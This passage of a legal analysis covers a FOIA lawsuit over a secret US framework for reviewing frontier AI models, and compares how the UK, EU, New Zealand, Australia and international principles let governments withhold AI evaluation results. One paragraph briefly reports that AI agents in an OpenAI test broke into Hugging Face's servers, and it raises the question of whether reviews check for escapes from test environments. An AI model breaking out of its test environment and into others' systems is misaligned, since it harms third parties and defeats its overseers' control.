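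Alternatively, someone may have classified the framework after the August 7 request. Obama's order allows this if a senior official takes responsibility for the decision. Government lawyers could also argue that a private briefing for a few companies is not public disclosure, and that courts have not required agencies to explain the timing of such decisions. These are good answers to a complaint about procedure, but they do less to show that disclosure would cause damage. If people without clearances read the framework in August, the government must explain how letting others read it in October would cause harm.

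It could reply that the companies promised confidentiality and that no foreign spies attended. That answer would be reasonable for a paragraph about where unreleased models are stored, but it is much less convincing for a rule about which documents a developer has to submit.

The White House official's point about unclassified material does not help the government, because Protect Democracy has filed a FOIA request, which the government can refuse only under an exemption.

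A government lawyer might also argue that the framework, if classified, falls outside the lawsuit, because Protect Democracy wrote in its complaint that it was not seeking classified information and that its requests did not cover the secret benchmarks or thresholds. But the organisation asked for the framework by description, and its concession depended on its belief that the text was unclassified. The government also responded by claiming exemptions, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had asked for the document. The concession does make it easy for officials to protect a threshold that appears in the text, because they can delete it and Protect Democracy has already said that it doesn't want it.

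### Who classified it, and at what level

The accounts of the letter do not identify who classified the framework. The cyber director's office sent the reply, but its director could have classified the framework only if he had received that authority since Obama's 2009 list. Among the other defendants, the Treasury and the science office can classify information up to Top Secret, and Commerce only up to Secret.

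Staff could also have marked the document derivatively, for example because it repeats a threshold that the NSA has classified. This would be ordinary, but it would explain the marking only for the sentence with the threshold, not for the other pages.

According to Bot Mutiny, the government claims in the letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase matches none of the order's three classification levels, though it is closest to the "exceptionally grave damage" of Top Secret. If officials did classify the framework as Top Secret, every company employee who read it needed a Top Secret clearance, and Commerce cannot have made the decision.

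The letter's wording may just be careless drafting. The government can point out that a letter to a requester is not a classification marking, and that Exemption 1 covers properly classified information at any level. It can later give the correct level in a sworn declaration. Judges usually forgive mistakes like this. But in *Halperin* an appeals court was troubled by an official who did not know the standard he was supposed to apply, so Protect Democracy has reason to ask what standard the official in this case used.

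The declaration will also need to describe the damage. The best argument for secrecy is probably that the framework would help someone steal an unreleased model, because it shows how the government guards these models and who can access them. That would fit category (g), on vulnerabilities and capabilities, but it would not justify keeping the exclusion of open models secret. The press has already reported the exclusion, and although a leak is not an official acknowledgment, it is now harder to imagine confirmation causing serious damage.

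### Whether seven pages can contain nothing releasable

The government claims that it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the 60 pages. For the framework, this is hard to believe. The government has already disclosed the document's title and date in its index. The document presumably also repeats some terms that the president published in June, such as the government's access for up to 30 days and the selection of trusted partners. Those terms are already in the Federal Register, so it is hard to argue that disclosing the sentences that repeat them would damage national security.

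Portion markings, if the document has them, would make the claim easier to check. A page without them would raise the question of how the official decided that all of the text was secret, though it would not prove that the text is harmless.

Government lawyers could argue that the public terms are so mixed up with the secret ones that only fragments would be left after redaction, though this is harder to argue about seven pages of instructions than about a long technical report. They could also rely on Exemption 5, since an unfinished draft of a policy may be exempt even if it contains no national-security information. That argument depends on whether the document was a draft.

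A judge could test both by reading the seven-page framework in private, which courts have been more willing to do with short records. A judge who found ordinary procedural rules in it might order their release or, more cautiously, tell the government to review the framework again and justify each deletion.

### Advice or adopted policy

Exemption 5 does not normally cover a policy that officials have adopted, and there is good evidence that they had adopted the framework. The White House told reporters that it had met the order's deadline, the document is dated the day before that deadline, and its title does not contain the word "draft". However, Bot Mutiny's account of the index calls the executive order a draft.

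The evidence that the framework was still a draft is weaker. Forlini described the August 4 meeting as a review of "the current draft of the proposal", and Mitchell reported in August that defenders of the secrecy said the document was still evolving. Officials may have finished a text for discussion on July 31 and planned to adopt it after hearing from the companies. If so, they should be able to produce a later version or explain why there is none. The narrowed request is for the framework that an official reportedly described as complete, so an agency that withheld an earlier draft without looking for the final text would not have searched adequately.

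The government could also argue that a voluntary framework is an offer to companies, not a rule, because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them. But the framework presumably also includes instructions for officials to follow when a developer accepts, such as who examines the model and who approves its partners. People need to see those instructions to know how the government is using its power, even if no company has to join.

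The privilege for presidential communications is more useful to the government, because it can cover a final document as well as the advice behind it. In 2013, a judge rejected a claim of this privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that agencies had circulated widely. The framework may have had fewer readers inside the government than that directive, but officials also showed it to private companies. This makes it hard to describe the framework as a confidence between the president and his advisers, or to claim that releasing it would discourage officials from speaking frankly to one another.

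The government's claim over the draft executive order is much stronger. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, write in *New AI Executive Order* that the administration abruptly withdrew an earlier version of the order when technology executives had already assembled for the signing. The May 24 draft predates the final order, which Trump signed on June 2. A discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel about what the order could authorise is close to the standard example of privileged legal advice, so a judge would probably let the government withhold most of it.

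But this draft is the only record the government cites on legal authority, and it predates the framework by more than two months and GOLD EAGLE by seven weeks. It may reflect what lawyers thought in May, but it cannot by itself establish what authority the agencies relied on once the programs existed. Protect Democracy alleges that the agencies have never identified a statute. The government could answer that it needs no special statute to invite companies to cooperate, and FOIA would not require it to write a legal memo for a requester. If the search found everything, the agencies launched both programs without any other document setting out their legal basis.

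### The partner lists and the missing GOLD EAGLE terms

The messages about trusted partners raise a different problem because companies supplied some of the information. The government says the lists came from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the cyber director's office for national security purposes. A customer list is ordinary commercial information, and many developers keep theirs private, so a judge may well allow the government to withhold the names under Exemption 4.

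There is also a plausible national-security argument for keeping the list of early users secret. Someone who wanted to steal or misuse a model that is good at hacking could use the list to look for a company that may be easier to break into than the developer. This danger is greatest before the public release. Once any customer can use the model, the list is less useful to a thief, although it could still reveal which companies tend to get early access.

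If officials had already classified the names withheld under Exemption 1 when they emailed them, they should have used a secure network and sent them only to people with clearances. If they used ordinary email, either the names were unclassified at the time or the senders broke the rules on handling classified information. The government may have a simple explanation, such as a secure system for working with AI labs, but it should give that explanation in its declaration.

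The case for hiding the names also does not justify withholding all 46 pages. An agency could delete each partner's name and still release the date of a message, the office that sent it and any standard conditions of access. It might even be able to release the number of partners for each model. Protect Democracy could learn from these details whether officials apply the same terms to everyone.

The earliest message is from June 25, five weeks before the framework's date. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI agreed at about that time to limit its new models to government-vetted partners. Officials were evidently approving partners before they had finished the written framework, so the messages do not prove that anyone was applying it. Later messages, from August and September, may show more about how the framework works in practice.

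Protect Democracy also suspects favouritism. In its request letters, it cited a Wall Street Journal report on Trump's close interest in how much companies donate to his political causes, and raised the possibility that donations affect which companies get favourable treatment. The letters give no example of a partner chosen for that reason. The government could reply that the names came from the developers' own customers, but officials still decided which of them to clear. Section 1.7(a) of Obama's order would forbid classifying the lists to hide favouritism, but courts have rarely accepted such allegations without direct evidence.

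The index contains no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the parties had agreed on a category for them. The White House announced in July that the clearinghouse had already started receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the terms may be held by an agency that was not sued or filed under a title the search missed. Any fault would lie in the search rather than in a misuse of secrecy. Protect Democracy can ask the agencies where they looked and which words they searched for.

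### Reactions to the secrecy

Critics on the left and right do not all want the same thing. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused Trump of failing to keep people safe from AI, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, objected both to the hidden details and to the review itself, which it thought would give China time to catch up. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing of advanced models but objects to the government doing it under secret rules.

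Smaller AI companies have a more practical interest. Protect Democracy, the plaintiff, argues that the large developers at the August meeting know what the government expects of them, while new companies that may depend on early access to the best models cannot find out how to become a trusted partner or why officials turned them down. It says independent programmers are in a similar position. No small company is a party to the case. Publishing a description of the selection process would address most of this concern without naming any partner.

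Protect Democracy filed declarations from five outsiders in support of its motion, including California state senator Josh Becker. It argued that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal framework required, so the state could duplicate or contradict it. Investors and businesses also had to make decisions about AI companies without knowing what rules those companies had accepted.

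Outside testers have a safety reason for wanting to see the framework. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy contrasts these disclosures with the government's silence and points out that testers cannot tell whether the federal review would look for such behaviour. The comparison is a little unfair, since the companies were explaining a past event and the government is protecting a test it still uses. But the government could say whether the review covers escapes from test environments without telling a model's developer how to pass.

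Some critics accept secrecy for the tests but not for the rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute took this position in August, and Protect Democracy took much the same position when it excluded benchmarks and thresholds from its lawsuit. TechRadar reports that the White House defends the secrecy on the grounds that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national-security tests may contain classified information. Hardly anyone disputes this. It would justify deleting a test method from the framework, but it does not explain why the government has withheld the whole document.

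The argument for publishing the rules would be stronger if the review became mandatory, because companies could no longer decline it, and it would be unfair to punish them for breaking rules the government had kept secret from them. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner, the Secure AI Development Act, that would replace the voluntary arrangement with mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties.

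## How British, European and international rules draw the line

Suppose a government test shows that an AI model can break into a company's network without human help. The report contains an overall score, a paragraph admitting that the testers started too late, and a transcript with a working attack. Almost any government could lawfully withhold the transcript, but it is less clear whether it could also withhold the score and the admission, which might embarrass officials or the model's developer without helping an attacker. American officials are not allowed to classify information to prevent embarrassment. New Zealand has adopted the same rule, while Britain and the European Union mostly control secrecy through the exceptions in their laws on access to documents.

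### British classification and freedom of information

The UK Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sets up an administrative system with three tiers: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Officials choose a tier based on the possible impact of a leak and how much interest they expect from spies and other attackers. Routine work is classified as OFFICIAL, so a British document can be classified without containing secret information.

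The Freedom of Information Act 2000 has no exemption for classified information as such. To refuse a request for a report marked SECRET, officials have to find an exemption that covers its contents, and the marking only suggests that one may apply.

The British policy, unlike the American one, does not appear to list forbidden purposes. The closest provision in the Freedom of Information Act is section 77, which makes it a crime to destroy or conceal a record to keep it from a requester who is entitled to it. An official who deleted a bad score after a request arrived could commit this offence, but one who classified the score too highly probably would not.

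Section 23 exempts information that certain security bodies supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to them. These bodies include MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The exemption is absolute, so officials do not have to show that disclosure would cause harm or consider whether it would benefit the public.

Section 24 covers other information if withholding it is "required for the purposes of safeguarding national security". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, explains in its guidance, *Section 24*, that this includes guarding against a cyberattack that widely disrupts public services. A finding about a model's hacking ability could therefore qualify. But the department must show that secrecy is reasonably necessary, and then weigh it against the public interest in disclosure. In the ICO's example, the House of Commons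 released some information about lost and stolen IT equipment but withheld technical details such as the names of IT systems. A department could likewise release a model's score on an AI evaluation but withhold the details of the attack.

Section 24 would not cover a harmless but embarrassing score, because national security does not require keeping it secret. Section 23 does not require secrecy to be necessary for national security, so the department could lawfully withhold even a harmless score if GCHQ supplied it. Proof that officials wanted to hide a mistake would not defeat the exemption. In this respect British law allows more secrecy than section 1.7(a) of Obama's order, though the NSA could reach much the same result through the statute that protects its activities.

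The exemptions in sections 23 and 24 are mutually exclusive, so a department that named the correct one would reveal whether a security body was involved. In *FCDO v Information Commissioner, Williams and Others (Sections 23 and 24)* (2021), the Upper Tribunal accepted that departments can avoid this by citing the two sections in the alternative. In November 2025, the commissioner accepted such a refusal from the Cabinet Office, which had withheld information from several named files (ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2025)). Someone seeking an AI evaluation might therefore never learn whether GCHQ had contributed to it, and would have to argue about the public interest without knowing whether it was relevant to the decision.

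A department can even refuse to confirm that it holds the information. Section 23 allows this if confirmation would disclose something about a security body, according to the ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact*. Ministers can also sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that the section 23 or section 24 exemption applies, although a tribunal can hear an appeal against the certificate.

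### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a civilian department that is not among the security bodies in section 23. But the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Its legal position therefore depends on where each piece of information came from and what it is about:

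- If AISI's staff run their own test and write down the score, DSIT would normally have to use section 24 or another exemption with a public-interest test.
- If GCHQ supplies a test scenario, section 23 covers the scenario.
- If AISI's staff use GCHQ's scenario to produce a score, DSIT could argue that the score relates to GCHQ. The argument is stronger if the score shows what GCHQ can detect than if it is only a percentage.
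- If AISI sends GCHQ a copy of a score it produced alone, it is much harder to see why the score would fall under section 23.

DSIT might also have grounds for withholding findings that are unrelated to national security. Section 41 protects information that a company gave the government in confidence, section 43 protects commercial interests, and section 22A covers unfinished research that the researchers intend to publish, if releasing it early would do harm. Section 22A fits an unfinished evaluation better than a completed one that officials have decided not to publish.

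In a February 2024 policy paper on evaluations, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It would publish only some results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. That May it published results for five models under the names of colours. Readers could see what leading models could do, while the anonymity kept criminals from learning which one to choose and spared the developers embarrassment. The institute has since become more open, and in 2026 it published cyber results for named models such as Mythos Preview.

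The institute's stated reasons for secrecy are legitimate, but it decides which results fit them, and no statute appears to require it to publish anything. It depends on companies for early access to their models, so it has some reason to avoid embarrassing them. It has published high scores for the best-known American models, which is evidence that this dependence has not kept it from publishing embarrassing results, though a high hacking score can also be good advertising for the company. A better test would be whether it publishes a finding that a partner's safeguards are poor when the partner objects.

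The ICO does not appear to have published a decision about any of the institute's evaluations. DSIT's *FOI release* concerns a request for the declaration of interests that technology investor Matt Clifford made for his role at the institute. DSIT handles such requests, but a declaration of interests does not raise the security questions that an evaluation would.

The closest decision is probably the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) on a request to DSIT about the 2024 general election. DSIT first refused two parts of the request under section 24. After the requester complained, it released the information sought in one part and, for the other, a report with some passages removed. The commissioner upheld the remaining deletions. The decision supports DSIT's right to withhold sensitive passages, but DSIT released the rest of the report only during the investigation. Someone who receives a blanket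 refusal for an AISI evaluation therefore has good reason to complain. Complaining is free, and requesters do not have to be British or live in Britain.

### The European Union's access rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. It also lets the European Commission demand information from those developers and test the models itself. EU law governs the information the Commission holds. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so French law would govern an evaluation by a French intelligence agency.

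Regulation 1049/2001 gives people a right of access to documents of the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament. Under Article 4(1), an institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, regardless of any public interest in releasing the document. Under Article 4(2), it must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest.

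The Court of Justice gives EU institutions considerable freedom to withhold documents on security grounds. José María Sison, a Filipino communist leader, sought the documents behind the Council's decision to put him on a terrorist list. In *Sison v Council* (2007), the Court held that judges should check whether the institution had followed the procedure, given reasons and stated the facts accurately, and whether it had made an obvious error or misused its powers. A requester can therefore allege an improper motive as a misuse of powers, although proving it would be as hard as in the United States.

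An institution must still show how disclosure could "specifically and actually" undermine the protected interest, as the Court held in *Council v In 't Veld* (2014), a case about a legal opinion on an agreement to share banking data with the United States. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. The Commission could easily meet that test for a working attack on unpatched software. To withhold a score on a public benchmark, it would have to explain what an attacker could learn from the score, and it could not rely on embarrassment, which does not count as harm to public security.

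Council Decision 2013/488, which sets rules for protecting EU classified information, has four classification levels. For the lowest, RESTRICTED, disclosure need only be "disadvantageous" to the interests of the EU or a member state. Those interests are wider than national security, so an official might argue that a bad score for Europe's leading AI company justifies the RESTRICTED marking. The decision requires authorities to classify information appropriately and only for as long as necessary, but it does not appear to list purposes for which classification is forbidden.

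If a document is classified CONFIDENTIAL or above for security reasons, Article 9 of the access regulation allows an institution to release it only if its originator agrees. In *Sison*, the Council did not have to name the states that had supplied some of the documents, because those states objected. Article 9 does not cover RESTRICTED documents, so the Commission would have to rely on the ordinary exceptions to withhold one.

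### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 governs what the Commission, national regulators and others do with information they obtain while applying the AI Act. They must respect its confidentiality in order to protect, among other things:

- trade secrets, including source code
- inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- information classified under EU or national law

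Regulators may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deleting the data helps security, but it could leave an outside reviewer with less evidence of why a regulator thought a model was safe.

Article 78 does not classify a company's evaluation or stop the company from publishing it. The article protects trade secrets, but an exception taken from a 2016 directive covers disclosures that reveal misconduct or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. This exception might protect an employee who revealed that a company had falsified its cyber tests, but it does not create a general right to see the tests.

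How Article 78 fits with the access regulation is unsettled. EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of document, such as its files on state subsidies, are confidential. The Commission might ask them to accept the same presumption for AI evaluations. It would then not have to examine each document separately, but skipping that step is a poor way to treat a file that contains both an exploit and a harmless score. A requester could still try to show that the presumption did not cover a particular document or that the public interest in disclosure outweighed it.

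The Commission can therefore withhold a damaging score without calling it a security secret, since a company can say that releasing the score would hurt sales. American agencies can use Exemption 4 similarly for information that companies supply. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI partly makes up for this, because companies that sign the safety chapter agree to publish summaries of their model reports where needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

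### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand has a list very similar to the American one. Gwyn (2018), in *A review of the New Zealand Security Classification System*, traced the list to American presidential orders since 1972 and found it in a 1983 New Zealand government handbook. Gwyn was then the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees New Zealand's intelligence agencies. The policy she reviewed attributed the list to the Official Information Act 1982, but she pointed out that it does not come from the Act's wording.

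The current version is in the New Zealand Government's *Revision of the Classification System Policy 2022* (2022), which officials submitted for approval in February 2022. A security board agreed to the policy that March, according to the country's official security website, as quoted in a New Zealand Government reply to an information request. The policy forbids using classification to withhold information inappropriately, and its examples match the four American ones almost word for word. The main difference is in the last example, which concerns information that does not need protection "in the public interest", while the American rule refers to national security. New Zealand's wording is broader because its classifications also protect things like privacy and commercial information.

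The policy also states that a classification cannot by itself justify withholding information. As Gwyn explained, officials must assess each request on its merits at the time. They have a conclusive reason to refuse if disclosure would be likely to prejudice New Zealand's security, defence or international relations. For many other interests, such as commercial confidentiality, they must weigh the public interest. A New Zealand agency could therefore withhold the working attack on security grounds, but not a score that only embarrassed the agency.

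The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) recommended a similar rule in 2004. It wanted the government's protective security manual to state that officials should not classify information for extraneous reasons, such as to conceal breaches of the law or prevent embarrassment. It also wanted most of the manual to be public. The government instead revised the manual and classified all of it, according to the ALRC's *Commonwealth information-handling manuals*. The commission later repeated its support for the recommendations.

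The government now publishes its security framework, and issued the latest version on July 1, 2026 (Australian Government's *PSPF Annual Release* (2026)). It is unclear whether this version contains the rule the commission wanted, so anyone with an Australian case would need to check the text. The framework is government policy and applies only as far as it is consistent with legislation (Australian Government's *Entities that must follow the PSPF*).

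At least one part of the Australian system protects the government's reputation. The Australian Department of Defence's *Guide to Assessing and Protecting Official Information* (2025) allows information to be marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive if its release could cause a "minor loss of confidence in government". A major loss can justify PROTECTED, the next level up. Under these rules, the admission that testers started too late could qualify for a marking just because it made the government look bad. Marking each paragraph separately is optional, so a reader may not be able to tell which part of a report is sensitive.

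Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982, by contrast, bars officials from considering embarrassment to the government, or a loss of confidence in it, when they weigh the public interest in releasing a document. The ban does not apply to the national security exemption, which involves no weighing, but that exemption requires damage to security, defence or international relations. A Defence official might lawfully mark an embarrassing score as sensitive and still have to release it on request.

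The following table applies the same question in each place. It assumes that the score would not help an attacker.

| Government | Can it withhold the working attack? | Can it withhold the embarrassing score? | Are there forbidden purposes for classification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, by classifying it | Not by classifying it, but another exemption may apply | Yes, in a presidential order |
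| United Kingdom | Yes, under section 24 | Not under section 24, but it can under section 23 if GCHQ supplied the score | Apparently not |
| European Union | Yes, to protect public security | Not on security grounds, but commercial interests may apply | Apparently not |
| New Zealand | Yes, to protect national security | Not on security grounds | Yes, in government policy |
| Australia | Yes, to protect national security | Not on security grounds | Recommended in 2004, but its current status is unclear |

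### The Johannesburg and Tshwane Principles

Lawyers and human-rights groups have tried to write standards for all governments. In October 1995, experts meeting in South Africa adopted the Johannesburg Principles on National Security, Freedom of Expression and Access to Information. Under Principle 2, a restriction is illegitimate if its "genuine purpose or demonstrable effect" is to protect interests unrelated to national security, for example by shielding a government from embarrassment or exposure of wrongdoing.

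The Johannesburg test is stricter than the American one because it considers the effect of secrecy. If an official sincerely believed that a score was dangerous, but classifying it only protected an agency's reputation, the secrecy would fail the test. A reviewer would not need evidence of an improper motive. But the principles also define national security narrowly, as a country's existence, its territory and its ability to respond to force. A criminal attack on a hospital might not meet that definition, so a government that followed the principles literally could struggle to justify classifying a finding that plainly needs secrecy.

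The Tshwane Principles of 2013 deal with such cases better. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres drafted them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. The principles let governments withhold intelligence methods, information that another country supplied in confidence, and specific measures for protecting critical infrastructure that depend on secrecy. They reject national-security claims whose real purpose or main impact is to protect officials from embarrassment or to conceal lawbreaking. They also call for the rules on classification to be public, which would weigh against keeping an entire AI review framework secret.

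Under the Tshwane Principles, governments facing an imminent threat to public health or safety should disclose all information that could help people prevent or reduce the harm. On a sensible reading, a government would warn hospitals about an unpatched flaw in their equipment but would not publish the exploit.

Neither set of principles is a treaty. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed the Tshwane Principles in 2013, but that did not make them binding, so a requester could not win a case by proving that an agency had ignored them. They can still help a judge or legislator interpret a vague term such as "national security".

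Binding treaties provide some support for public access to government information. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to seek and receive information, and allows restrictions that are necessary for national security. The United States ratified it with a declaration that the covenant's main rights are not directly enforceable in American courts. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights recognised a limited right of access to government information for groups that act as public watchdogs. Britain is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, but its courts have been reluctant to read such a right into domestic law.

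### When two governments share a test

A joint evaluation has to satisfy both governments' rules, so either partner may be able to keep the result secret. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. Both governments were willing to publish the joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year, and on Kimi K3 in 2026.

If Britain and the United States disagree about whether to classify a result, the American rules strongly favour secrecy. Obama's Executive Order 13526 presumes that disclosing results would damage national security if an ally shared them in confidence or they came from a confidential joint test. Section 2001.54 of the implementing regulations requires agencies to classify even unclassified foreign information that they receive in confidence. A British test score with no marking above OFFICIAL could therefore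 become classified when AISI sends it to Washington.

The presumption replaces only the official's description of damage, so the official still may not classify the score to hide an error or protect a company. Otherwise, an agency could make an embarrassing result easier to classify just by inviting an ally to join the test.

*Weatherhead v. United States* (1998) shows how much the presumption matters. Leslie Weatherhead, a lawyer, requested a British government letter about the extradition of two women to the United States. The State Department asked the British for permission to release it, and classified it after they refused. Clinton's order, then in force, did not presume damage, and a federal appeals court ordered disclosure because the government had not shown that releasing the letter would cause any harm. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the letter's substance turned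 out to be no longer secret. The government released the letter, and the Court set the ruling aside. President Bush restored the presumption in 2003, so a requester would find it harder to win on the same argument today.

In Britain, section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act protects confidential information obtained from another state. Officials must weigh the public interest, but the risk that the United States would share less in future is a serious argument for secrecy. If the material is classified, the UK Government's *Guidance 1.5* gives ultimate responsibility for protecting it to a separate body, the UK National Security Authority, so AISI could not publish an American secret just because it judged the secret harmless.

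Suppose the two institutes find that an American company's safeguards fail, and only the British want to publish. If AISI's staff ran the test themselves, Britain could probably publish the score unless the joint arrangement or an agreement with the company forbade it. If American staff ran the test, Britain would have to get American consent or risk damaging the partnership. Either government could also blame the other for secrecy it wanted itself, and outsiders would find this hard to check.

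The institutes could avoid much of this by agreeing on publication before they start. Each could keep the right to publish scores from its own runs, and a partner that objects could have 30 days to identify the harmful passage and explain the danger in writing. Governments may dislike binding themselves before they know the results, but an agreement made then is less likely to depend on whom the results would embarrass.

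A requester seeking a result that the institutes have not published should ask each government who ran the test, whether the arrangement required confidentiality, and whether the partner still objects to releasing the result. Filing in both countries is worthwhile because a British release would make it much harder for the US government to claim that Britain still expected the result to stay confidential.
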